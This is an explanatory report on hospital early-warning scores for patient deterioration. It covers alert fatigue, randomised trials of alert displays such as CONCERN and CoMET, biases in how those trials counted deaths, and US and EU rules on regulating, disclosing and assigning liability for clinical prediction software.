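Staff may fail to respond for reasons other than fatigue. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, which included observations of staff at work, describes one nurse who didn't know that a patient had a high score. Other staff took no action because they considered the readings usual for the patient. Staff also didn't always call again when a patient's readings stayed equally abnormal. Some of these decisions were probably right, since a person with chronic lung disease may always have low oxygen. If an alert doesn't account for such a history, nurses have to make the same judgment repeatedly.

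Every method of reducing alerts leaves some patients without one. Stanford's high threshold misses four in five events. RWJBarnabas's six-hour pause prevents repeated messages, but a patient the team saw two hours ago may have become much worse since. Mount Sinai later adopted a simpler routine on its step-down units, which provide a level of care between intensive care and an ordinary ward. Each day, intensive care doctors visit the 15 patients with the highest scores. This fixes the workload in advance, but when many patients are very sick, the sixteenth is not visited and may be sicker than the first was the day before.

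### Patients who never trigger an alert

A nurse who answers an alert has less time for other patients. Kaiser's study, unusually, checked whether those patients were harmed. The ratio for deaths among patients who never reached the threshold was 0.97, with an upper limit of 1.02. At that limit, the programme would have caused less than one extra death per 1,000 ward patients, compared with the estimated three it prevented. These patients took very slightly longer to leave hospital. Kaiser's rapid response nurses have no patients of their own, so the result may not hold in hospitals where nurses leave their regular patients to answer alerts.

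A low score or the absence of an alert may also falsely reassure staff. Kaiser's figures imply that about half of the ward patients who died in hospital never reached the alert threshold during that stay. Some of them had probably chosen comfort care after admission, or died in intensive care after a transfer that the model hadn't predicted. The share is still far too high for anyone to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety.

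Evidence is mixed on whether nurses rely on scores in place of their own judgment. In the ward observations, nurses often mentioned patients who worried them but had not triggered an alert, and one said that he used his own judgment as well as the score. *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management* summarises an Australian review of 23 articles, which found evidence that nurses relied heavily on scores instead of assessing the patient. This evidence does not show how many patients come to harm.

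Kaiser's result for patients without alerts is also somewhat encouraging, but its ward staff never saw the scores, so they could not have taken reassurance from a low one. The RWJBarnabas figures cover only high-risk patients, so they don't show what happened to patients who scored below 60.

At Stanford, false reassurance could make the alerts look beneficial. Regression discontinuity measures the gap in outcomes between patients just above and just below the threshold. If staff paid less attention to patients at 64 because no alert had come, those patients would do worse and the gap would widen, even if the alerts did nothing for patients at 66. Gallo and colleagues' analysis of hidden scores doesn't rule this out, because nobody receives alerts when scores are hidden, so the lack of one can't reassure staff. The hospital could check by comparing patients who scored between 58 and 64 before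 and after the alerts began. If escalations in that group rose, some of the apparent benefit would reflect harm to patients below the threshold.

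## Ward scores shown to staff with no required response

Kaiser Permanente, Stanford and RWJBarnabas decided in advance what staff should do when a score passed the threshold. A hospital can instead show staff a prediction and let them decide how to respond, which costs less. In MARS-ED, one of several randomised trials of this approach, emergency department doctors changed the plan for one of 644 patients. On hospital wards, trials in St. Louis and Virginia found no reduction in deaths or emergency transfers to intensive care, but a much larger trial in the northeastern United States reported that a coloured icon lowered the risk of death by more than a third.

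### A page to the charge nurse

*A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013) describes a Washington University study on eight medical wards of Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. A logistic regression model used 36 measurements from the previous 24 hours to predict transfer to intensive care. The researchers paired wards with similar past alert rates and randomly chose one from each pair. On those four wards, the software paged the charge nurse, who supervises the shift. It stored the alerts for the other four without sending them.

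The researchers told the charge nurses to assess the patient and phone the doctor, or to call the rapid response team if the patient was already much worse. They didn't specify any treatment or check whether the nurses made the calls.

Between January and December 2011, 2,353 of 20,031 patients triggered an alert. These patients were 5.3 times as likely to go to intensive care as the others (15.2% versus 2.9%). Paging the nurse about an alert did not significantly change patients' outcomes.

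| Patients who triggered an alert | Nurse paged (1,194) | Alert hidden (1,159) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care | 192 (16.1%) | 166 (14.3%) |
| Died in hospital | 127 (10.6%) | 117 (10.1%) |
| Median stay | 7.1 days | 6.9 days |

The result for deaths is compatible with a range from 1.9 fewer to 3.0 more per 100 patients, if patients are treated as independent. The true range is wider, because patients on a ward share staff and only eight wards took part. Still, an effect as large as the 3.8 fewer deaths per 100 that Kaiser estimated for its programme looks unlikely here.

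The alerts came a median of 25.5 hours before a move to intensive care, so they weren't especially late, and there were only about 1.5 per ward per day. But most of the strongest predictors were vital signs from the previous four hours, such as breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. Ward staff had taken these readings themselves, and the researchers suggest that the alert may have given the charge nurse no new information.

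Many alerts were also false. When the researchers chose the threshold, they expected 40% of patients with alerts (30 of every 75) to need intensive care. They had based this estimate on a single 24-hour window for each patient, but the live system recalculated the score with every new reading.

### The same alerts sent to a rapid response nurse

In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef and colleagues (2014) tested sending alerts to a rapid response nurse who had no other duties. Over four months in 2013, 571 patients on the same eight wards triggered an alert. A computer randomly assigned 286 of them to have the alert sent to the nurse's phone and 285 to have it hidden. The trial did require the nurse to visit the patient within 20 minutes, but it left treatment decisions to the nurse and doctors.

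In the alert group, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care and 7.3% died in hospital, compared with 18.2% and 7.7% in the other group. The average stay was a day shorter with alerts (8.4 days against 9.4).

Care differed less between the groups than the design might suggest, because ward nurses could call the rapid response team themselves. A rapid response nurse telephoned the doctors of 28.7% of patients in the alert group and 19.6% of patients whose alerts were hidden. Calls to the team from these wards had risen from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012, and an alert adds less where nurses already call for help readily.

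The trial was also far too small to show an effect on deaths. The odds ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.76. Detecting a 16% fall in deaths, the size Kaiser reported, would take about 6,800 patients in each group.

Kollef and colleagues came to doubt their own main outcome, transfer to intensive care, because an early transfer may be what a deteriorating patient needs. They call it a possible "soft landing" and suggest counting deaths from any cause within 30 days instead.

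### Risk displays that belonged to beds

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) used information that staff could not have worked out for themselves. It tested the University of Virginia's CoMET software, which uses the heart's electrical signal, laboratory results and vital signs to estimate how far a patient's risk of deterioration has risen above normal. The trial took place on an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery floor, where monitors showed the score for only some beds.

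*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for the trial. The researchers divided the rooms into 14 groups of about six beds and randomly reassigned the groups every two months. If a score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested but did not require that the nurse assess the patient and consider alerting a doctor or nurse practitioner. The main outcome was the number of hours in the first 21 days without an emergency move to intensive care, emergency surgery or intubation, a cardiac arrest or death.

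Across 10,422 hospital visits, Keim-Malpass and colleagues found no difference in this outcome. The score identified sicker people, since patients with a large spike in their score stayed 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 for the others. Among patients who had an emergency, those in display beds had more hours free of events, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of display beds, and the analysis stopped following patients when they moved. This avoids bias only if patients who move have the same prospects as those who stay, but staff tended to move sicker patients into display beds, presumably to see their scores.

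Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom would have an emergency without the display, and the display prevents 40% of emergencies. In the group in ordinary beds, staff worry about 20 of those 50 and move them to display beds in time.

| Emergencies (invented figures) | Display beds | Ordinary beds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 30 | 50 |
| 20 patients move, and the analysis drops them | 30 | 30 |
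| 20 patients move, and the analysis keeps them in their first group | 30 | 42 |

The second row shows no benefit, although there is a real one. The researchers expected to lose 11% of patients and enlarged the trial to allow for it, but extra patients only make an estimate more precise and don't correct a bias caused by which patients leave. Keeping everyone in the group of their first bed, as in the last row, makes the effect look smaller than it is but doesn't hide it.

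Assigning the display to patients instead of beds would remove the reason to move anyone. But the same nurses looked after beds with and without the display, so a nurse who has learned from CoMET to watch for certain changes may start noticing them in patients without a display too.

### An early warning from nurses' record-keeping

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change, as Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) describe in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. The patient may look paler, seem slightly confused or take longer to recover after being turned in bed. The electronic record has no obvious field for these signs, but a worried nurse comes back sooner, takes extra readings and writes more comments, and the record stores the time of every entry.

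The CONCERN Early Warning System looks for these patterns. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them every six. Another nurse may hold back a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 when it is usually about 90. CONCERN is meant to replace the coloured note that a nurse could once put on the front of a paper chart. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, electronic records have no equivalent of that note, and doctors rarely read the comments that nurses enter in them.

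A gradient-boosted model recalculates the risk of deterioration every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers can see the icon and double-click it for the reasons. Hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

A signal of this kind works only while nurses' habits stay the same. Suppose 100 patients on a group of wards get extra checks and 20 of them deteriorate, so extra checks indicate a 20% risk. The hospital then starts extra checks on another 100 patients, only 2 of whom deteriorate. Extra checks now indicate an 11% risk, though no patient's health has changed. Nurses might also add entries to turn an icon red and get a doctor's attention, which could help the patient but would change what the icon means. If a red icon prompts more checks, those checks could also help keep it red.

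Workload can also affect the signal. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a Johns Hopkins nurse researcher who was not an author of the trial, points out that record-keeping varies even between nurses on one unit, and that busy nurses may enter readings long after taking them. The signal could therefore be weakest when a ward is short-staffed and its patients are in most danger.

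The developers' original plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months in case nurses changed how they kept records. After a check at the first health system, they decided that no update was necessary and used one version throughout. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that the approach also predicted deterioration in data from 208 other US hospitals. That is good evidence that nurses' record-keeping reveals their worry in many hospitals, but those nurses didn't know that their entries would affect a score.

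### What the CONCERN trial found

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not, with 37 in each group. The units were in four hospitals across two health systems, and each system took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and used the first of several events in each stay.

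| First event in the stay | With the icon (33,024 stays) | Without it (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (5.5 per 1,000) | 265 (9.5 per 1,000) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Unanticipated ICU transfer | 505 (15.3 per 1,000) | 377 (13.5 per 1,000) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (44.2 per 1,000) | 1,578 (56.6 per 1,000) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |

The hazard of death, meaning the rate of death among patients still being followed, was 35.6% lower with the icon, and the hazard of ICU transfer was 24.9% higher. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. Rossetti and colleagues argue that the icon led staff to move patients to intensive care earlier, while treatment could still save them.

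### Deaths after the first event

Follow-up for these results stopped at a patient's first event, so someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there two days later counted as a transfer, not a death. Statisticians call the transfer a competing event because it prevents the analysis from recording the death. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% and 0.95% for the published trial, and a calculation that using the icon for 250 patients prevents one death. These rates match the first-event deaths in the table, so they have the same limitation.

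Counting only deaths on the ward could mislead. In an invented example, ten patients on each of two wards will die whatever anyone does. On the ward without the icon, all ten die. On the ward with the icon, staff notice four of the ten earlier and move them to intensive care, where they die. The analysis counts ten deaths on the first ward and six on the second, which is 40% fewer, although the icon saved nobody.

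The trial's figures limit how much of the result extra ICU transfers could explain. Per 1,000 stays, the icon group had 4.0 fewer deaths and 1.8 more ICU transfers. If the icon only added transfers, and every extra patient later died, those deaths would account for less than half of the difference. The adjusted hazard ratios leave more room for doubt, because they imply about 3.4 fewer deaths and 3.4 more transfers per 1,000 stays. Even then, nearly all the extra patients would have to die in intensive care to cancel the benefit, which is improbable.

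Sepsis may have the opposite effect. It was the first event for more patients without the icon than with it, so the analysis probably missed more later deaths in the group without the icon. A full count of deaths could show a larger or smaller benefit than the published one. The analysis plan, as described in the supplement, includes survival models but no separate analysis of competing events.

Lee, Cato and colleagues come closest to filling this gap in *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*. They found that, among 1,013 stays in the trial that included an unanticipated ICU transfer, patients from wards with the icon were less likely to die in hospital than those from other wards. This counts against the idea that staff were merely moving dying patients. But the icon could also have led staff to transfer people who were less ill, which would lower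 the death rate among transferred patients even if nobody's outcome improved. The same may have happened in RWJBarnabas's red band.

### Who was in each group

The trial's exclusions may matter more. The analysis left out patients who had an order for comfort care, or an order not to resuscitate or intubate, if it came before any of the trial's events. Some of these orders must have come during the stay, after the icon was visible. If the icon led more patients to choose comfort care, the analysis would omit their deaths and the icon would appear to save lives. The CHARTwatch results may have the same problem.

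If the icon group had died at the same rate as the group without the icon, it would have had about 314 deaths instead of 181. Excluding an extra 133 patients who went on to die from the icon group would therefore produce the whole difference, and the trial excluded 18,156 stays for all reasons combined. Nothing shows that this happened, but comparing the number of such orders in the two groups would be a simple check.

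Randomising units also produced somewhat unequal groups. The icon group had 28 ordinary units and 9 intensive care units, while the other group had 25 and 12. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted the hazard ratios for whether a patient was in intensive care at the time. That adjustment treats all intensive care units alike, though some have far higher death rates than others. With only 21 intensive care units in the trial, a few could skew the comparison. The original plan included six months of data from before the trial, which could have shown whether the two groups of units already differed. The researchers dropped the pre-trial data when they decided to analyse individual patients.

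The imbalance is a particular concern for length of stay, which averaged 158 hours with the icon and 173 without. The model used for this comparison did not adjust for intensive care, where patients tend to be sicker. Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% reduction, but their ratio of 0.914 corresponds to 8.6%. A reduction of 15 hours per patient is also large for an icon. If the icon affected only one patient in ten, each of them would have to go home about six days sooner to produce that average. A green icon might have encouraged doctors to discharge other patients earlier, but a difference between the units seems at least as likely.

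Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, as they had between beds in Virginia. The CONCERN researchers kept these patients and assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. However, if staff on a ward without the icon missed a patient's decline and the patient died after moving to a unit with it, the death would count against the icon.

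### Why the results might differ

The results may differ partly because the systems gave staff different information. In St. Louis, the software sent nurses a summary of readings that ward staff had just taken. CONCERN showed nurses' worry to doctors, who can order treatment. But CoMET also gave staff new information and didn't help, so new information can't be enough on its own.

It may matter whether staff know what to do about a warning. A rising CoMET score could mean bleeding, infection or failing lungs, and the nurse has to work out which. Keim-Malpass and colleagues cite an earlier trial that displayed a similar heart-rate score for more than 3,000 very premature babies, in which deaths fell by 20%. That score was designed to detect sepsis, so the obvious response to a rise was to test for infection and start antibiotics. Like a high CoMET score, a red CONCERN icon does not identify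 the problem, but a doctor who sees it can ask the nurse what is wrong.

Sending the warning to a doctor may help too. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. The doctors received warnings about patients whose electrocardiograms indicated a high risk of death, and the trial met its main outcome.

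The way the score appeared on screen is a less convincing explanation, because CONCERN's icon was easier to overlook than the Virginia score. The Virginia researchers also held more than 50 training sessions before the trial began and planned for coordinators to discuss the scores on ward rounds.

Differences between the patients could explain more. Many patients on the Virginia heart floor were already on continuous monitors, so the display may have had fewer unnoticed declines to reveal. CONCERN covered a wider range of wards. It also ran during the pandemic, when short staffing probably made deteriorating patients easier to miss, but the Virginia trial began in January 2021 under similar pressure.

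The choice of outcome could explain much of the contrast. Keim-Malpass and colleagues counted an emergency ICU transfer as a bad event, so a display that led to more transfers and fewer deaths could have shown no overall effect. Adding deaths and ICU transfers in the CONCERN trial gives 20.8 per 1,000 stays with the icon and 23.0 without. Dividing by the average stay in each group gives roughly 3.1 and 3.2 per 1,000 days in hospital. CONCERN would therefore also have appeared to have almost no effect on a measure close to Virginia's.

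When a response is optional, staff don't act on many alerts. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, staff reassessed or treated 48% of the 2,906 patients with alerts within 24 hours. Those patients had about half as many cardiac arrests as the rest, but any patient whose heart stopped before staff responded was presumably counted among the rest. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test a similar score by introducing it at several hospitals in random order.

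CONCERN probably did some good, but it is hard to believe that an icon cut deaths by a third when Kaiser's dedicated nurses achieved about half that reduction. Rossetti and colleagues promised to share the trial's data with approved researchers within six months of publication. Those researchers could assign every in-hospital death to the unit where the patient first stayed, which would account for both deaths after transfer and moves between units. To resolve the question about comfort care, they would also need the records of the patients the trial excluded.

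## Which scores regulators check

When Edelson and colleagues published their Yale comparison in October 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared two of the three proprietary scores, eCART and the Rothman Index, as medical devices. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of the three, had not been through that review. But a cleared score was not necessarily better, since the Rothman Index ranked the Yale patients no better than NEWS.

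### What clearance required of eCART

The FDA cleared AgileMD's eCART on 21 June 2024 through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. According to the FDA documents in Innolitics' *K233253 · Agilemd, Inc. · QNL · Jun 21, 2024 · Cardiovascular*, the comparison device was CLEWICU, which predicts breathing failure and unstable circulation in intensive care patients. The FDA accepted that using eCART on ordinary wards raised no different safety questions.

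Companies that make devices in eCART's category must also analyse possible hazards, validate the algorithm on independent data from representative patients, and assess whether staff might misread the output. The label must describe the patients in the validation study and the device's expected performance.

AgileMD's main evidence was the accuracy test on past and live admissions that Churpek and colleagues also reported. It included results by race. At the lower alert threshold, eCART flagged 52.3% of the readings that preceded a deterioration in White patients (its sensitivity), 48.1% in Black patients and 46.6% in American Indian and Alaska Native patients. PPV was about 9% in each group.

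None of this evidence shows whether patients do better when a hospital uses eCART. The cleared description says that staff should not base treatment decisions on the score alone, and it lets each hospital decide how to respond. Edelson and colleagues cite a separate study by Winslow and colleagues, in which hospitals that introduced an earlier version of eCART had fewer deaths among high-risk patients, earlier ICU transfers and more frequent checks of vital signs. Unlike the FDA's review, that study tested a score together with a response.

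The Rothman Index had an easier review. The FDA cleared it as a type of cardiac monitor on the basis of three retrospective studies, according to Innolitics' *K172959 · Perahealth, Inc. · MWI · May 1, 2018 · Cardiovascular*. The comparison device was a children's early warning score that combines seven bedside observations. Edelson and colleagues cite criticism of the FDA for accepting comparisons with devices that don't use AI, and for clearing models without peer-reviewed assessments.

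The FDA has since reviewed sepsis software in a separate category. It cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis alert on 30 April 2026. Innolitics' *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc. · SAK · Apr 30, 2026 · General Hospital* lists a target for positive agreement (roughly, sensitivity) that required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80%. The result was 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%, so the FDA seems to have cleared the alert even though it missed that target.

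### The test for software that isn't a device

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result.
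3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The previous version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* of September 2022, interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software failed the criterion if it supported time-critical decisions or gave a risk score for a specific disease or condition. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking, and expected it to be worse when staff were in a hurry.

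The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current, slightly corrected version. The revision removed both of those limits from its definition of the third criterion. Under the revision, the FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to National Law Review, the FDA doesn't explain in the guidance how it will decide that only one option is appropriate.

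Software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. For example, the FDA would not enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart attacks from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it would enforce them if the program predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) therefore finds that the FDA's approach has not fundamentally changed.

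### A ward alert and a readmission score

The table applies the four criteria to a typical alert for deterioration and to a score that a hospital calculates once, at discharge.

| Criterion | Ward alert | Readmission score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fails if it analyses frequent repeated readings | Passes if it uses diagnoses, past stays and single test results |
| 2. Ordinary medical information | Fails if the readings form a pattern | Passes |
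| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Probably fails, because an alarm is a specific output | Probably passes if staff choose the response |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Can pass if the developer explains the inputs, data and testing |

The ward alert is a device because failing one criterion is enough to make it one. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration and alert staff. That example doesn't depend on machine learning, so a program that calculated NEWS from hourly readings and paged a nurse would presumably be a device too, although a nurse can add up the same points on paper without any regulatory review.

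Readmission scores are harder to classify. A points table such as LACE is easy to explain, but a language model that reads clinical notes, such as NYUTron, might fail the fourth criterion. Kaiser Permanente's software assigned patients to follow-up automatically, so it is hard to describe it as supporting a professional's decision. The FDA also treats software as a device if it predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily readings, such as those from a wearable monitor. A readmission score that kept using such readings after the patient went home would probably also count as a device.

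Some scores are exempt even if they don't meet the four criteria. A separate clause of the same law exempts administrative software, including programs that analyse past insurance claims to predict future use of care. The cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied fits that description closely, and so does a bed manager's forecast.

FDA guidance is not binding, and a score's legal status doesn't show whether anyone has reviewed it. MedCity News (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have operated as general decision support, without FDA review.

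### Disclosure duties that end on 28 December

A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic record systems. Since January 2025, a rule that ONC (2024) published in January 2024 has required certified systems that offer a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about it. These include who paid for the tool, its training data, its test results, its known risks and the plan for monitoring it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The rule also required developers to manage the tool's risks.

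These duties could apply to a score like Epic's whether or not the FDA had reviewed it. They required disclosure to users rather than to the public, but a hospital could still check the disclosed information. According to Edelson and colleagues, neither Epic's index nor the Rothman Index had a full public table of its accuracy at every threshold before the Yale study.

ONC is now removing both the disclosure and risk-management duties. The final rule removes the disclosure requirements even though it cuts only 14 of the 60 certification criteria, compared with 34 in the original proposal. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect 60 days later, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the end date for both duties, so they still apply in early December.

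ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy and oversee software, and that a committee can use a description of the training data even if no nurse opens it.

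Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and some companies publish it voluntarily. AgileMD, for instance, lists eCART in a public registry of models. A large hospital system can insist on such terms more easily than a small rural hospital can, and small hospitals already check their models less often.

### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including almost every US hospital. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to hospitals' use of "patient care decision support tools", whether or not the tools use AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

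This rule covers more scores than device law does, because it includes points tables and software from any source. But the duty to search for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, so a hospital that looked only for tools using race would miss the bias in SOFA and the cost score, which did not use race. The general ban on discrimination could still apply, but someone would first have to compare the scores with patients' outcomes.

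### Two routes to high risk in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for the prediction or prognosis of disease. If doctors use its output to decide on diagnosis or treatment, the software is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess software in these classes before it is sold. A ward alert would therefore normally need this assessment. A readmission score would need it if the score guides treatment, but probably not if managers use the score only to plan staffing. Hospitals that build software for their own patients can avoid the assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

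The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, good-quality data, record-keeping and human oversight. A prediction model is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, as most ward alerts do, or if it is on the Act's own list, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A triage tool that a hospital builds itself could therefore be high-risk even if it doesn't need a notified body. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile people, and predicting a person's health from their data counts as profiling.

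The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed systems and 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale by then will mostly stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to put off improvements. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of the direct scope of the high-risk requirements, so the 2028 date may matter less.

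### Who has to watch a score after installation

After clearance, eCART's manufacturer, AgileMD, still has to maintain a quality system, investigate faults and report certain deaths and serious injuries linked to the device. But these reports depend on somebody noticing the link. If eCART gives a low score to a patient who dies that night, staff may see the death as the ordinary course of the illness.

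After 28 December, no federal rule will require developers to monitor the performance of a score that the FDA hasn't reviewed, according to Nonalgorithmic. The hospital will have to monitor the score itself or pay the developer to do it. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording how often staff override a tool, citing a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate after clinical review was 84%. Measuring how often reviewers disagreed with the software requires a record of both decisions.

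Counting alert overrides alone is a poor test of a ward score, because it leaves out patients who never trigger an alert. A hospital also has to count the patients with low scores who deteriorate.

EU law divides responsibility between manufacturers and hospitals more explicitly. Manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, hospitals will have to monitor a system's performance, report serious incidents and assign trained people to oversee it.

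### Liability for following or ignoring a score

A US patient who sues a doctor or nurse for negligence generally has to prove that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused the injury. A doctor who sends a patient home because of a low score can't simply blame the software, particularly if its label warns against relying on the score alone. Ignoring a correct alert isn't automatically negligent. About ten in eleven alerts at eCART's lower threshold are false, so a reasonable nurse may sometimes put another patient first.

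The nurse's legal position is weaker if hospital policy required a visit within 20 minutes and nobody went. The policy can be evidence of what reasonable care involved, and the software will have recorded when the alert went off. Even a display that requires no response, such as the CONCERN icon, can leave evidence that it showed a warning. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore lead staff to respond to alerts they believe are false, taking time away from other patients.

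The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and, in many states, for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment. A patient may also sue the manufacturer, though US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. FDA clearance gives the manufacturer limited protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker part cleared through the 510(k) route, partly because the FDA reviews such devices for equivalence rather than safety.

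The EU is making it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. An injured patient must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. National law still decides whether a doctor or hospital was negligent. A separate proposal on liability for AI would have made some negligence claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

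### Lighter or stricter rules

FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Review does take time. Bayesian Health applied in March 2025 and waited almost 14 months. A new submission may also be necessary when a company changes its software significantly, which could discourage the local tuning and retraining that prediction models need. (The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, which reduces this problem.)

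There is also a legal argument for lighter rules. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the lawyer Brad Thompson attacked the 2022 guidance for adding a test of whether a decision is time-critical, which Congress hadn't written into the law. He has a point about the wording, since none of the law's four criteria mentions urgency. But the FDA answers that a hurried nurse can't review the basis for an alert, which is a sensible reading of the fourth criterion.

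Edelson and colleagues argue for more oversight because the scores they tested differed widely in accuracy. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in eCART, which would gain if the FDA enforced its rules against uncleared competitors, but the differences they found are large enough to take seriously. Edelson and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which clinicians tended to follow AI advice even when it was biased. That weakens the case for exempting software just because a professional can review its reasoning.

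Stricter enforcement of current rules would probably remove some inaccurate scores, but it wouldn't show which alerts help patients. The FDA could ask companies to compare their scores with NEWS on the same patients. This would cost little because hospitals already record the necessary observations. The FDA could also require companies to run a controlled study, after clearance, of a specified response to the alert, at least for alerts that thousands of wards will use. Both measures would cost companies more than the disclosure rule did. That rule mostly required information that a careful developer should already have, so the case for removing it is weaker than the case for speeding up device review.
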